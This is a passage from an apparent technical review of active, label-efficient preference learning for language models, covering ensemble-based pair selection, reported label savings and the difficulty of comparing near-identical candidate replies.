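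The experiment left the language model unchanged. Its "trained" version wrote 100 replies and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so it could only find good replies that Gemini Nano already wrote fairly often. The experiment shows how to learn a reward with fewer labels but does not address the harder problem of reaching new behavior.

### A larger test with a changing model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model as well in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a follow-up from the same group at Google DeepMind. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had already learned from demonstrations. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the teacher. The training set had 200,000 different prompts.

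Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. The current model writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which share one large language model underneath, predicts the teacher's choice for every pair of replies.
3. The algorithm sends the teacher the pair with the largest variance in those predictions, one pair per prompt.
4. The reward model and then the language model learn from the 64 answers before the next cycle starts.

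The baseline collected all its labels on replies from the initial model, then trained the reward model and the language model once. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance the baseline reached with 200,000.

That saving comes from updating both models after every batch as well as from choosing better pairs. The baseline, by contrast, keeps collecting labels on its starting behavior. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that updates just as often as the new method but picks two of the 16 replies at random. It did much better than the baseline, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved the results further, but they don't report a separate label saving for each change. To stop performance from collapsing during continuous training, they added a small positive constant to the training signal for every reply.

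This method chooses pairs essentially by infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better now because the candidates come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer labels go to replies the model would no longer write. Hu and colleagues got a similar benefit with robots by asking only about recent clips.

The abstract also predicts that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with the baseline, a 1,000-fold gain. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to the results and extending the baseline from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. Small errors in the fitted curve could greatly change the predicted gain, so the tenfold reduction in labels is the more reliable result.

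Both studies used simulated teachers and came from one research group, but a tenfold saving is still larger than most selection rules have achieved with robots. This is probably because a pretrained model can easily write 16 sensible replies to one prompt, which form 120 pairs and give a selection rule useful pairs to choose from. An untrained robot's clips often don't. The extra computation needed to measure uncertainty also seems manageable. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes such methods as generally too computationally demanding for large models, but the ensemble in the 2026 study adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

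### Candidates that are too much alike

A strong prior can also make comparisons less informative, because both candidates may be good in the same way. Asghari and colleagues asked the initial Gemma model whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a teacher could not usefully rank. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", for which a label would be informative. Passive sampling can waste a label on a pair like the first.

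When the simulated teacher in the 2024 study judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, a rough indication that ordinary pairs are close in quality. A teacher who picks the better reply 75% of the time would be about that consistent. That accuracy corresponds to a reward difference of about 1 and, in the two-hypothesis calculation, to less than 0.2 bits per answer. This is far more information than a teacher provides by comparing two clips of a twitching robot, but much less than by judging a pair with a clear winner.

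The problem grows as the model improves. In *Llama 2*, annotators rated a growing share of pairs of replies nearly equal as the chat model got better. The helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 81% of pairs in which they rated one reply "significantly better" but on only 55% of those they rated negligibly different. Bai and colleagues' reward model was right about 74% of comparisons from the initial model and 67% of those from the later, better-trained models.

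Preference training can narrow the range of candidates further, because it makes a model's output less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several versions of their model to the crowdworkers at once. Meta drew the two replies from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling. *RightDiff* instead filters its pairs. For the last stage of training, it keeps only 5,000 pairs that its reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, which removes those the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

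Similar candidates usually do less harm to a language model than to a robot. If two replies are equally good, choosing the wrong one matters little, whereas a robot learns nothing about walking from comparisons between similar twitches. The problem is serious when none of the candidates shows a particular flaw or skill. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model only on replies from models, then tested it on a pair that people had written. One was an admission of not knowing how US presidential elections work. The other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors, and the reward model strongly preferred it. Bai and colleagues suggest that the training data had included no reply like that. If so, more comparisons of the usual candidates might not have corrected the preference.
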